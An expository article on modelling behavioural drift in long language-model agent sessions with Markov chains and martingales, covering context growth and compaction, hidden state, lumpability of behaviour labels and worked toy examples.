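# Markov and Martingale Models of Drift in Long Language-Model Agent Sessions

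## Language-model sessions as random processes

Markov processes and martingales are two kinds of random process, which is something that changes over time partly by chance. In a Markov process, the present state includes everything from the past that helps to predict the next state. A standard example is a deck of cards being shuffled repeatedly. In a martingale, the next change averages zero, whatever has happened so far. The standard example is a gambler's money over a run of fair bets.

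A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Its behaviour changes partly by chance, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and software draws one at random. Two runs from the same start can therefore diverge. Over hundreds or thousands of steps, an agent's behaviour can drift from where it began, and Markov processes and martingales are both candidates for describing that drift.

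### What happens in one session

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, some facts about the machine and the user's request. It sends this text, called the context, to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the agent runs the command, appends the request and the result to the context, and sends the updated context back to the model. If the user replies to the final message, the cycle starts again with the history still in the context.

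The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the context ordinarily grows at its end and loses nothing. Each request is stateless, meaning that Codex resends the conversation every time and does not rely on the server to store it. The agent also edits files on the user's machine, outside the conversation, and may later read them back.

A step is one model call together with its tool result. A turn is everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, and according to Bolin, a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from people using Codex CLI or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and one session with 1,242 turns took 9,643 steps.

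An agent's context can fill up within a few model calls. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide for developers, Isabella He (2026) ran a research agent over eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The agent's context held 1,058 tokens at the first model call, 166,043 at the second and 335,279 at the fifth and last. The text of the documents made up 96% of that final total. A model with a context window of 200,000 tokens would have stopped after three calls.

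The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so the session can continue. Anthropic's API does this by default at 150,000 tokens. Compaction is, in He's words, "lossy by design". The summary should keep goals, decisions and main findings, but it drops exact wording and the order of events. Codex also compacts automatically, and its replacement context includes an encrypted item that outside analysts cannot read. A lighter method, tool-result clearing, replaces old tool outputs with placeholders but keeps the record of the calls. Ding and colleagues counted 169 compactions in 42 of their 57 sessions. A long session is therefore a series of stretches in which the context only grows, separated by jumps at which much of it is removed.

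### Two meanings of drift

People who build agents use "drift" for a change in how the agent acts or answers over a session, compared with its start or with some reference. This is behavioural drift. In probability theory the word has a narrower sense. The drift of a quantity $X$ at step $t$ is the part of its next change that one can expect from the past:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1}-X_t \mid X_0,\dots,X_t].$$

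This is predictable drift, and whether a score wanders or stays steady does not show whether it is present. Suppose a score starts at 0 and a fair coin moves it up or down by 1 at each step. Earlier scores don't help predict the direction of the next move, so predictable drift is zero throughout, yet after 100 steps the score is typically about 10 away from where it began. Now suppose random shocks push a score off its starting level and it tends to return. Its next change is predictable whenever it is off that level, even though it stays near that level over the whole session.

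Both senses require a quantity to track, and studies choose different ones. The simplest is correctness, scored 1 or 0 for each step or task. Another is a behaviour label, which sorts steps into a few categories, such as searching, editing and testing, or into pass and fail. For example, Ding and colleagues ask for one shell command with no preamble and use a fixed rule to check whether the reply complies. They also have a judge model rate replies from 0 to 3 for how well they keep the usual assistant manner, and compare the rating with the one the tested model gets after filler text of equal length. They ask these questions in a copy of the session, which they then discard, because a question asked in the session itself would become part of the context and could alter the behaviour under study.

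Other studies follow a stated probability, the number a model gives for how likely some claim is, as evidence accumulates. Still others use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. If the model under test gives the next token $y$ probability $q_t(y)$ at turn $t$, and a reference model given the same history gives it $p_t(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

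KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With only two possible tokens, $q=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$, it is 0.51 using natural logarithms. Swapping $q$ and $p$ gives 0.37, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense and the order has to be stated.

*Drift No More* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) used $D_t$ to measure drift, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the reference. On a rewriting task, the running average of $D_t$ settled near 17.5 for an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and near 15 for the larger 70B version. The level of $D_t$ measures disagreement between the tested model and the reference, and only its movement over the session is relevant to drift. A high level may only mean that the two models write differently, as they would in a fresh conversation. $D_t$ can also change when the tested model's behavior has not, because the reference responds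 to the growing history too.

### Markov chains

Berestycki (2023), in *Stochastic processes*, defines a stochastic process as a sequence of random variables $X_0, X_1, X_2,\dots$ with values in some set, the state space. The process is a Markov chain if, for every step $n$ and every possible history,

$$\mathbb{P}(X_{n+1}=y \mid X_0=x_0,\dots,X_{n-1}=x_{n-1},\,X_n=x)=P_n(x,y).$$

The left side could depend on the entire history, but the right side depends only on the present state $x$, the next state $y$ and the step number. The numbers $P_n(x,y)$ form the transition matrix, which has a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Each row sums to 1. The chain is time-homogeneous if the same matrix $P$ applies at every step.

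Take an invented agent that is either on task (state 0) or off task (state 1), with

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

An agent on task strays at the next step with probability 0.1, and an agent off task recovers with probability 0.3. If $P$ is the transition matrix, the entry of $P^n$ for $x$ and $y$ is the probability of being in state $y$ exactly $n$ steps after being in state $x$. After five steps, the probability of being off task is 0.31 for an agent that started off task and 0.23 for one that started on task. After twenty steps, the starting state makes practically no difference, and both probabilities are close to 0.25.

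That limit is the stationary distribution, here $\pi=(0.75,\,0.25)$. It satisfies $\pi P=\pi$, so a chain that starts with these probabilities keeps them at every later step. Long-run behavior depends strongly on the chance of recovery. If that chance drops from 0.3 to 0, then $P(1,1)=1$ and "off task" becomes an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. The agent still strays with probability only 0.1 per step, but after 50 steps the chance that it is still on task is about 0.5%.

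The Markov property is a much weaker condition than independence. If successive labels were independent, the two rows of $P$ would be identical and the present label would not help predict the next. The chain in the example is Markov, but the chance of being off task next is 70% after an off-task step and 10% after an on-task step. An analyst who finds that errors tend to follow errors has therefore ruled out independence but has no evidence yet against the Markov property. Such evidence would be that the probabilities for the next label differ between steps with the same present state but different pasts.

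When such a difference turns up, one can often repair the model by enlarging the state. A chain of order $m$ is one whose next state depends on the latest $m$ states:

$$\mathbb{P}(X_{n+1}=y\mid X_0,\dots,X_n)=\mathbb{P}(X_{n+1}=y\mid X_{n-m+1},\dots,X_n).$$

An order-$m$ chain becomes an ordinary first-order chain if the last $m$ labels together count as one state, but the number of states grows exponentially with $m$. With five behaviour labels and $m = 3$, there are 125 states with four free probabilities each, so 500 numbers to estimate. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole context as the state, which makes the chain exact but its transition matrix enormous.

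A similar method handles transition probabilities that change during a session by adding the step number to the state. Berestycki notes that if $X$ is Markov, the pair $(n, X_n)$ is always a time-homogeneous chain. This helps little in practice, because a session passes each step number only once, so a single run has no repeated visits from which to estimate transition probabilities. The chain also has no stationary distribution, since the step number never returns to an earlier value.

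### Martingales

A sequence of numbers is a martingale if each $X_n$ has a finite average size, $\mathbb{E}|X_n|<\infty$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{n+1}\mid X_0,\dots,X_n]=X_n .$$

Given everything so far, the best forecast of the next value is the present one. If the left side is always at least $X_n$, the process is a submartingale, and if it is always at most $X_n$, it is a supermartingale. Chen's *Martingales and Gambling* gives the example of a casino gambler's fortune in European roulette, which is a supermartingale because a dollar bet on a single number loses $1/37$ of a dollar on average.

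The martingale condition constrains only the average of the next value given the past. The spread around that average may depend on the past in any way. The condition implies that the mean over many runs stays constant, $\mathbb{E}X_0=\mathbb{E}X_1=\cdots$, but some processes with a constant mean are not martingales. The on-task/off-task chain is an example. When started from its stationary distribution, it has 25% of sessions off task at every step. But the expected next change is $+0.1$ for a session in state 0 and $-0.3$ for a session in state 1, and these predictable changes cancel only when averaged across sessions.

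Whether a game is fair also depends on the information used to compute the expectation. Chen shows that a game that is fair given the full record of outcomes is also fair given only the gambler's past fortunes, since the outcomes determine the fortunes. The converse does not hold, and a drift score may look like a fair game to someone who has only the earlier scores but be quite predictable to someone who reads the transcript and sees that the user has just asked for a more casual tone.

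Some quantities cannot be martingales because of the values they take. If a 0/1 correctness label is now 0, its next value can average 0 only if it is certain to be 0, because no negative value can offset a possible 1. A label of 1 must likewise stay 1, so a 0/1 label that ever changes is not a martingale. The same argument applies to any measure of distance from an agent's own starting behaviour, which begins at zero and cannot be negative. Such a distance either never changes or changes in a partly predictable way. Labels such as "searching" and "editing" have no average, so they cannot be martingales, but they can be the states of a Markov chain. Signed scores and probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 could still be martingales.

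### Neither property implies the other

A process can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

| Process | Markov? | Martingale? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score moves by $+1$ or $-1$ on a fair coin | Yes | Yes | From 5 it goes to 4 or 6, average 5, however it reached 5 |
| The on-task/off-task chain above | Yes | No | From 0 the next value averages 0.1 |
| Fair bets, with later stakes set by the first toss | No | Yes | From 12 the next value is 11 or 13 in some histories and 9 or 15 in others, average 12 in both |
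| An error label: 10% chance of error per step until the first error, 50% at every step after it | No | No | After labels 0, 0 the next averages 0.1; after 1, 0 it averages 0.5 |

A gambler has 10 dollars and bets on three tosses of a fair coin, staking 1 dollar on the first. If she wins it, she stakes 1 dollar on each remaining toss, and if she loses it, she stakes 3. She can therefore reach 12 dollars after two tosses either by winning both (10, 11, 12) or by losing the first and winning the second (10, 9, 12). The third toss leaves her with 11 or 13 dollars in the first case and 9 or 15 in the second. The distribution of her next fortune depends on how she reached 12 dollars, so the sequence of fortunes is not a Markov chain. It is still a martingale, because each bet is fair and her expected fortune after the next toss always equals her present fortune.

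Chen proves the general fact behind this. Let $Z_n$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of earlier tosses, and let the stake $b_n$ be any function of those earlier tosses that keeps the bet within the gambler's means. Once the earlier tosses are known the stake is a fixed number, so the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[b_n Z_n\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{n-1}]=b_n\,\mathbb{E}[Z_n]=0 .$$

A martingale's past can thus affect how far it moves without indicating the direction. For example, an agent's early choice of a risky plan could widen the swings in a later score while leaving their average at zero.

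Recording the stake along with the fortune makes the betting process Markov, and recording whether any error has occurred does the same for the error label. Extra information can stop a process from being a martingale, but it cannot turn a process into one. By Chen's argument about information, a process that is predictable from its own past remains predictable to anyone who knows that past and more.

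The model that Dongre and colleagues propose for their divergence score belongs with the chains that are Markov and not martingales. They write

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a systematic push that depends on the present level, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of an intervention such as reminding the model of its goal. If the noise is independent of the past and the interventions follow a fixed schedule, the next value depends on the history only through $D_t$. To look for a push they regress the next change on the present level, $D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall, and the expected change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$. Their estimate of $D^*$ for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For a martingale $a$ and $b$ would both be zero, and no level would be special.

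### Stating the question

Whether agent drift is Markov or a martingale depends on which variable represents the drift. The error label above is not Markov by itself but becomes Markov with one extra bit of state. Similarly, the probability of being correct can be a martingale even though a correctness label cannot.

How well a model fits also depends on the session's length and the unit of time, which may be a token, a step or a turn. Suppose an unbounded score has a predictable push of 0.001 per step and independent random noise of size 0.1. Over 8 steps, the push adds up to 0.008 and the noise to about 0.28, so the push would be too small to notice and the fair-game model would seem to fit, even though it is wrong. Over 9,643 steps, the length of the longest run that Ding and colleagues probed in detail, the push adds up to 9.6, nearly as much as the noise, at about 9.8. The rewriting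 task of Dongre and colleagues lasted 8 turns, and a model that fits well at that length may fail badly over a working day.

To be usable, the question therefore needs a quantity $X_t$, a state $S_t$ that an observer can compute from the session so far, and a length $N$ in a stated unit. There are then two things to determine for $t$ up to $N$. Do the earlier states $S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}$ still help to predict $S_{t+1}$ once $S_t$ is known? Does $X_{t+1}-X_t$ average zero given the recorded history?

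## The full context as a Markov state

A language model generating text is exactly a Markov chain if the state is its entire context. Zekri and colleagues prove this for any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window. This state is only text, without labels or scores. Text can't be averaged, so the martingale property doesn't apply to it.

### The transition rule

Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $K$ the size of the window. A state is any sequence of 1 to $K$ tokens. Given a context $u=u_1\dots u_k$, the model computes a probability $f(v\mid u)$ for every token $v$, and software draws one. With probability $f(v\mid u)$, the next context is therefore

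$$u'=\begin{cases}u_1u_2\dots u_k\,v & \text{if } k<K,\\ u_2u_3\dots u_K\,v & \text{if } k=K.\end{cases}$$

Each step adds one token to the context and, if the context is already full, drops the oldest one. Every other transition has probability zero. The model's weights are fixed, the model takes no input from outside the context, and each draw uses fresh randomness. Earlier contexts therefore affect the next one only through the present one, which is the Markov property.

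*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats the tokens as a process of order $K$, so the state has to include the last $K$ tokens rather than just the latest one. The sliding window of those $K$ tokens is a first-order Markov chain. This argument requires a finite window, so Zekri and colleagues exclude recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a numerical memory forward from text of any length.

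With $T=2$ and $K=3$ it is possible to list every state. There are two contexts of one token (0 and 1), four of two tokens and eight of three, which makes 14. From 01 the chain can move to 010 or 011, and from the full context 011 it can move to 110 or 111. Each row of the $14\times14$ transition matrix has two non-zero entries, so 28 of its 196 entries are non-zero. In general the number of states is

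$$T+T^2+\dots+T^K=\frac{T(T^K-1)}{T-1}.$$

Zekri and colleagues calculate that the transition matrix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries. Current context windows are far larger. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Vocabularies usually have $10^4$ to $10^5$ tokens, according to Aboulalaâ, so a model with such a window has between $10^{4{,}000{,}000}$ and about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible contexts. Nobody can estimate a matrix of this size by counting transitions in recorded sessions. The only practical way to access it is to run the model on a context, which computes one row.

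### The long-run distribution

A full context never becomes short again under this rule, so contexts of fewer than $K$ tokens are transient, meaning that the chain eventually leaves them for good. Any full context can lead to any other in exactly $K$ steps, because the model only has to generate the target's $K$ tokens in order. Each of those tokens has a positive probability because softmax, the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. The chain also has no fixed period, since a context that repeats one token $K$ times can be followed by itself.

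From these facts Zekri and colleagues derive a unique stationary distribution $\pi$, which is the same for every prompt. They also bound the speed of convergence. Let $Q$ be the transition matrix and $\varepsilon$ the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in $K$ steps. Then for every $n\ge K$,

$$\left|(Q^n)_{ij}-\pi_j\right|\le(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1}.$$

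The left side is the gap between the probability of being in context $j$ after $n$ tokens, starting from $i$, and the long-run share of $j$. The right side is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$ for every $K$ tokens. Over each block of $K$ tokens, every starting context leads to every full context with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching $j$ across all starting contexts is multiplied by at most $1-2\varepsilon$.

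For a real model, the bound is useless as an estimate of time. The probabilities of the $T^K$ full contexts sum to 1, so $\varepsilon$ can't exceed $1/T^K$. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a window of a million, this limit is $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$, and the right side stays close to 1 for longer than any computer could run. Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for three real language models with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, which is too large for any of those models.

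The chain may converge much faster than the bound guarantees. Suppose a model with $T=2$ and $K=3$ ignores its context and picks each token by a fair coin toss. After three tokens, the prompt has left the context and the chain is exactly at its stationary distribution. Here $\varepsilon=1/8$, and the bound after 30 tokens is still $(3/4)^9$, or about 0.075.

### Temperature in a toy model

Temperature divides the model's scores before the softmax. Values above 1 make the probabilities more equal, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. To study its effect, Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model with $T=2$ and $K=3$ on a string of 40 binary digits. Each digit was 0 if the sum of the previous three was even and 1 if it was odd. Running the model on all 14 contexts gave them the complete transition matrix.

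At temperature 1, the chain took about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution. At temperature 2 it took about 30, and at 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

The parity rule helps explain the difference. If the model follows it exactly, the eight full contexts split into four closed cycles: 000 leads to itself, 111 leads to itself, 010 and 101 alternate, and 001 leads to 011, then 110, then 100, then back to 001. A model that has learned the rule can leave its cycle only by drawing a digit that breaks the rule. Such digits are extremely rare at low temperature, so the starting context affects later output for a very long time.

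A chain at its stationary distribution keeps moving at random among contexts, although the probability of being in each context has stopped changing. Zekri and colleagues suggest that reaching this distribution should send a model into a deterministic loop of repetitions, a familiar fault of language models, but that doesn't follow. Loops are more typical of low temperature, where convergence is slowest.

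### Decoding settings that break the theorem

The proof requires every token to have a positive probability after every full context. A single exception makes $\varepsilon$ zero, because if the model can never produce token $v$ after context $u$, no path of $K$ steps leads from $u$ to a context that begins with $v$. Aboulalaâ describes the usual decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing a token from the model's probabilities.

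| Setting | Tokens that remain possible | Is $\varepsilon>0$? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at any positive temperature | All | Yes, though it may be tiny |
| Greedy decoding | Only the most probable one | No |
| Top-$k$ | The $k$ most probable | No, if $k<T$ |
| Top-$p$ | The smallest set whose total probability reaches $p$ | No, if the set ever omits a token |
| Typical sampling | Those whose negative log-probability is close to the average for that context | No, if the set ever omits a token |

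According to Aboulalaâ, top-$p$ is the default in deployed conversational systems, so the theorem's condition usually fails in practice. Text generation remains a Markov chain under all of these settings, but it is no longer guaranteed to have a unique long-run distribution. For example, greedy decoding of the parity rule has a separate stationary distribution for each of the four cycles, and the prompt determines which one applies.

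A unique distribution can still exist when $\varepsilon=0$. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that a similar chain, built from an n-gram model that predicts each token from the previous $n-1$, converges if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no fixed period. The number of possible full contexts has millions of digits, so nobody can check this condition by going through them all.

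The end of a text is another exception. Aboulalaâ treats the end-of-sequence token as an absorbing state. If a model is certain to stop eventually, the long-run distribution assigns all probability to the stopped state and doesn't describe the model's behaviour before it stops.

### Most sessions end before the window is full

Even with ideal sampling, the stationary distribution has little bearing on drift. Until the window is full, each context is one token longer than the last, so no state recurs and $\pi$ gives all these contexts probability zero. The bound applies from $n=K$, but its exponent is zero through $n=2K-1$, so its right side equals 1 and any two probabilities satisfy it. With a million-token window, it therefore places no restriction on the first two million tokens. The research agent in He's guide finished at 335,279 tokens, well inside the transient part of such a chain.

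During this growing phase, the Markov property places almost no restriction on the process. Every earlier context is a prefix of the present one, so the present context contains the whole history, and any process is Markov if its state is its complete history. We therefore can't use the property to infer whether an agent grows more careless after 300,000 tokens. That depends on how $f(v\mid u)$ changes as $u$ gets longer, and the theorem holds for any pattern of change. The property becomes a real restriction only when something drops out of the context.

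### What an agent's state must include

Zekri and colleagues assume that a full context drops its oldest token. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* says some chat interfaces can work this way, with a rolling "first in, first out" window. But for long agent sessions, Anthropic's *Context windows* names compaction as the main strategy.

*RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents that compact their own contexts, formalises compaction as a step that begins when the context reaches a trigger length $L$. Each later summary covers the previous summary and whatever came after it. The trigger and the method vary among products. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex sends its whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, while Claude Code first tries steps that use less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs. In Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*,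 the default trigger is 90% of the window, and a different, usually cheaper model can write the summary.

An agent's next step also depends on things outside its context. A sufficient state has four parts:

$$S_t=(C_t,\,E_t,\,H_t,\,M_t).$$

$C_t$ is the context. $E_t$ is everything that the tools can read or change, including files, databases, external memory and remote services, together with whatever affects the user's next message. $H_t$ holds the agent program's own variables, such as its compaction threshold and any unfinished calls. $M_t$ is the served model with its decoding settings, including the model that writes summaries if that is a different one. One step then runs as follows:

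1. The model draws an action $A_t$ with the probabilities that $M_t$ assigns given $C_t$.
2. The tools carry out the action. Their response $O_t$ and the new environment $E_{t+1}$ depend on $E_t$ and $A_t$.
3. The agent program appends $A_t$ and $O_t$ to the context. If the result is too long, a model draws a summary of it, and the program builds $C_{t+1}$ from that summary.

If changes in $H_t$ and $M_t$ also depend only on the present state, the whole process is a Markov chain. It remains one under compaction, even though the summary loses information, because a detail that has left the context can affect later steps only if it survives somewhere in $S_t$, for instance in a file. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often keep the full transcript in storage but send the model only the compacted version. If the agent has a tool that can search the transcript, the transcript belongs in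 $E_t$.

Compaction changes the chain's long-run behavior. It repeatedly makes the context short again, so short contexts are no longer transient. Many full contexts are now impossible because the agent puts the same standing instructions at the start of every one. The environment may also never return to an earlier condition. If the agent writes to a log file that only grows, for example, no complete state of context and environment can occur twice, so there is no stationary distribution.

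Published models of agents differ in how much of this they include. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, treats the content of the context window as the state and the agent program, including its context management, as part of the environment. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes an agent-training system, uses a partially observable process in which the model's input is only the visible part of the agent's full state. The second description fits a long session better, since two agents with identical contexts can be working on different files.

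### Hidden files and changed models

In a hypothetical example, two agents set a time limit in a configuration file early in their sessions, one to 5 seconds and the other to 50. After compaction, both contexts read "time limit set; run the tests next". The tests fail with probability 0.8 under the short limit and 0.1 under the long one. If both cases are equally common, an observer who has only the present context predicts failure with probability 0.45. An observer who also kept the earlier context knows which limit was set and predicts 0.8 or 0.1. The earlier context improves the prediction, so the present context alone is not a Markov state, but the present context and the file together are.

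Outside analysts have the same problem because they can't read the encrypted item in Codex's compacted context. Two contexts that look alike in a log may differ in a part that affects the model's next output.

The served model matters as much as the files. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies sentences that a model processes repeatedly, for example by translating them into another language and back. Its transition probabilities are the same in every round because the model, prompt template and decoding settings stay fixed. Tirmazi and colleagues observe that many agents switch among several language models, which breaks this condition.

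Suppose version A of a model answers in a certain format with probability 0.9 and version B does so with probability 0.1. A session is equally likely to run on either version, so someone who doesn't know the version predicts the format with probability 0.5. If they know that an earlier reply, since deleted from the context, used the format, the probability of version A rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next reply uses the format becomes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. The next reply therefore appears to depend on the deleted one, although neither version uses deleted text.

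If a provider replaces the model mid-session, say at step 500, the transition probabilities change at that step. An analyst who compares the steps before and after will find behavioural drift and may attribute it to the session's length, even though a new session with the replacement model would have shown the same change. Recording the model version at every step helps avoid this mistake. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* also includes random variation in the serving system in the transition probabilities. This works if the variation is independent from step to step, but a server fault that lasts an hour is another hidden part of the state.

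### Smaller states and shorter descriptions

A state as large as $S_t$ is correct but useless for estimation, which is a good reason to look for a smaller one. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for a short program that updates a compact state after every interaction. Agents that used the learned state did about as well as agents with the full history, with a difference in success rate of +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

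If such an agent reads only its compact state, that state replaces $C_t$ in the chain above, and the process is Markov by construction. But even if this agent succeeds as often as the original, the compact state may not be a Markov state for the original agent, because two histories can give the same chance of finishing the task and still lead to different next steps.

Another approach keeps the long memory and simplifies its effect. Usatenko, Melnyk and Pritula (2026), in *Additive Multi-Step Markov Chains and the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider sequences of 0s and 1s in which each of the last $N$ symbols makes its own contribution to the next:

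$$\mathbb{P}(a_i=1\mid a_{i-N},\dots,a_{i-1})=\bar a+\sum_{r=1}^{N}F(r)\,(a_{i-r}-\bar a).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the long-run share of 1s, and the memory function $F(r)$ gives the influence of the symbol $r$ places back. If $\bar a=0.5$, $F$ is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the latest three symbols, and those symbols are 1, 1 and 0 (latest first), then the probability of another 1 is $0.5+0.15+0.10-0.05=0.7$. A general binary chain of order 10 has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ free probabilities, while the additive version has 11 numbers. Solving a set of linear equations gives $F$ from the correlations between symbols at different distances.

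Usatenko and colleagues then simplify further, to a chain that depends only on the number of 1s among the last $N$ symbols. In a simulated example with $N=10$, this chain was less predictable than the additive chain it approximated, because it discarded the information in the symbols' order.

The savings depend on strong assumptions. The alphabet is binary, so the formula suits a pass/fail label better than text. All the conditional probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1, which greedy decoding violates. Past symbols must not interact, but words often do. For example, "not" changes the effect of the word after it.

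An additive chain can fail badly on a parity rule. Suppose each digit follows the toy model's parity rule with probability 0.9. All eight three-digit contexts are then equally common in the long run, and none of the last three digits is individually correlated with the next one. With $N=3$ the equations give $F(r)=0$ throughout, so the additive chain predicts 0.5 every time, although someone who knew the rule would be right nine times in ten. Raising $N$ to 4 recovers part of the pattern, because the next digit equals the one four places back with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$.

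Stationarity is the most restrictive assumption for modeling drift because it keeps the expected share of 1s constant throughout the sequence. An additive chain can represent long runs of failures and a slow return to the average after an unusual start, but not an agent whose average failure rate keeps rising over a session. Usatenko and colleagues tested their formulas only on simulated sequences and left the comparison with text from language models to future work.

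## Why a summary of the session can lose the Markov property

Nobody can estimate a transition matrix for whole contexts, so researchers fit Markov chains to short labels instead. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each message in a run to an activity such as "search" or "edit". Its twelve public datasets have 6 to 42 activities each. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes an agent's state with a list of true/false conditions that matter for safety. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) records features of each step, such as the tool type and error code, and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar steps under one label.

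Each of these labels is a function of the full state $S_t$. The sequence of full states is Markov, but the sequence of labels may not be. Two sessions can have the same label now and differ in their files or their earlier mistakes. If that difference affects the next label, earlier labels may help predict it. Merging a chain's states "typically disrupts the Markov property", according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), which cites work going back to 1958.

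### The condition for merging states

A theorem of the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gives the exact condition. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate it for a chain with transition matrix $P$ whose states fall into groups $A_1,\dots,A_r$, one per label. The labels form a Markov chain from every starting distribution, with the same transition probabilities each time, if and only if, for every pair of groups $A_i$ and $A_j$,

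$$\sum_{y\in A_j}P(x,y)\ \text{ has the same value for every } x\in A_i .$$

A chain is lumpable if all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group, even if they lead to different members of that group. Knowing the exact state then does not improve a forecast of the next label.

Some labels used to summarize a session give no reason to expect the Markov property to hold. For example, *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks to predict when it would leak data. The paper tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used so far, and whether its latest action can be undone. The combinations give 60 states, which twelve rules reduce to five risk labels, from SAFE to VIOLATED.

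Suppose one agent has read sensitive data with read-only tools, and another has read less sensitive internal data but has already used the network. The rules label both MILD. If each now sends an email, which can't be undone, the first agent becomes VIOLATED and the second stays MILD. The two agents could still have the same total probability of reaching each label if their other choices offset this difference, but the rules don't guarantee this.

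Two groupings always preserve the Markov property: giving every state its own label, and giving all states the same one. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) points out that for some chains no other grouping does. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, cite a proof that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains, though the labels may still form a higher-order Markov chain. Small changes to the transition probabilities will therefore usually destroy the property. In real agent sessions, the next label will almost always depend to some degree on labels before the current one, so the practical question is how strong that dependence is.

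Atay and colleagues derive a limit on that memory. If $Y_t$ is the label at step $t$, then

$$I(Y_{t+1};\,Y_0,\dots,Y_{t-1}\mid Y_t)\ \le\ I(Y_{t+1};\,S_t\mid Y_t).$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one variable helps to predict another when the present label is already known. The left side measures this for the earlier labels and the right side for the full state, so the inequality means that earlier labels can never help more than the full state would.

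### A past error that stays in the context

Take an invented agent that makes more mistakes once its context contains a mistake. It has three true states: $C_0$ (correct, no past error), $W$ (wrong) and $C_1$ (correct, with a past error in the context). In that order, the transition matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05&0\\0&0.5&0.5\\0&0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every session starts in $C_0$, and an observer sees only "correct" or "wrong". The label "correct" covers both $C_0$ and $C_1$, but the chance of moving to $W$ is 0.05 from $C_0$ and 0.3 from $C_1$, so the Kemeny–Snell condition fails.

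A higher-order chain cannot fix this exactly. Suppose an analyst predicts from the last $k$ labels, and all of them are "correct". If the session has been correct from the start, the next step has a 5% chance of being an error. If the agent made an error just before those $k$ steps, the chance is 30%. Both histories are possible for every $k$, so no finite order is enough.

One extra bit, recording whether there has been any earlier error, fixes this, as it did for the simpler error label in the opening section. The bit separates $C_0$ from $C_1$, and the observer can compute it from the labels. The full label history therefore identifies the true state, and the two sides of the inequality above are equal.

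A different grouping of the same three states is Markov. If one label covers $C_0$ and another covers both $W$ and $C_1$, the condition holds because neither $W$ nor $C_1$ ever leads back to $C_0$. The label then records only whether an error has ever occurred, so it doesn't show whether the current step is correct. It switches from "no" to "yes" with probability 0.05 per step and then stays at "yes".

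Ignoring the bit leads to a large forecasting error. The agent eventually leaves $C_0$ for good, and in the long run its moves between $W$ and $C_1$ must balance:

$$0.5\,\pi_W=0.3\,\pi_{C_1},\qquad \pi_W+\pi_{C_1}=1,\qquad\text{so } \pi_W=0.375 .$$

The agent is wrong 37.5% of the time. An analyst who measures the error rate in fresh sessions will find 0.05. Using that rate and the recovery rate of 0.5 in a two-state chain, the analyst would then calculate that the agent is wrong $0.05/(0.05+0.5)$, or 9.1%, of the time. The true chance of being wrong is already 17.5% at step 10 and rises to 35% at step 50.

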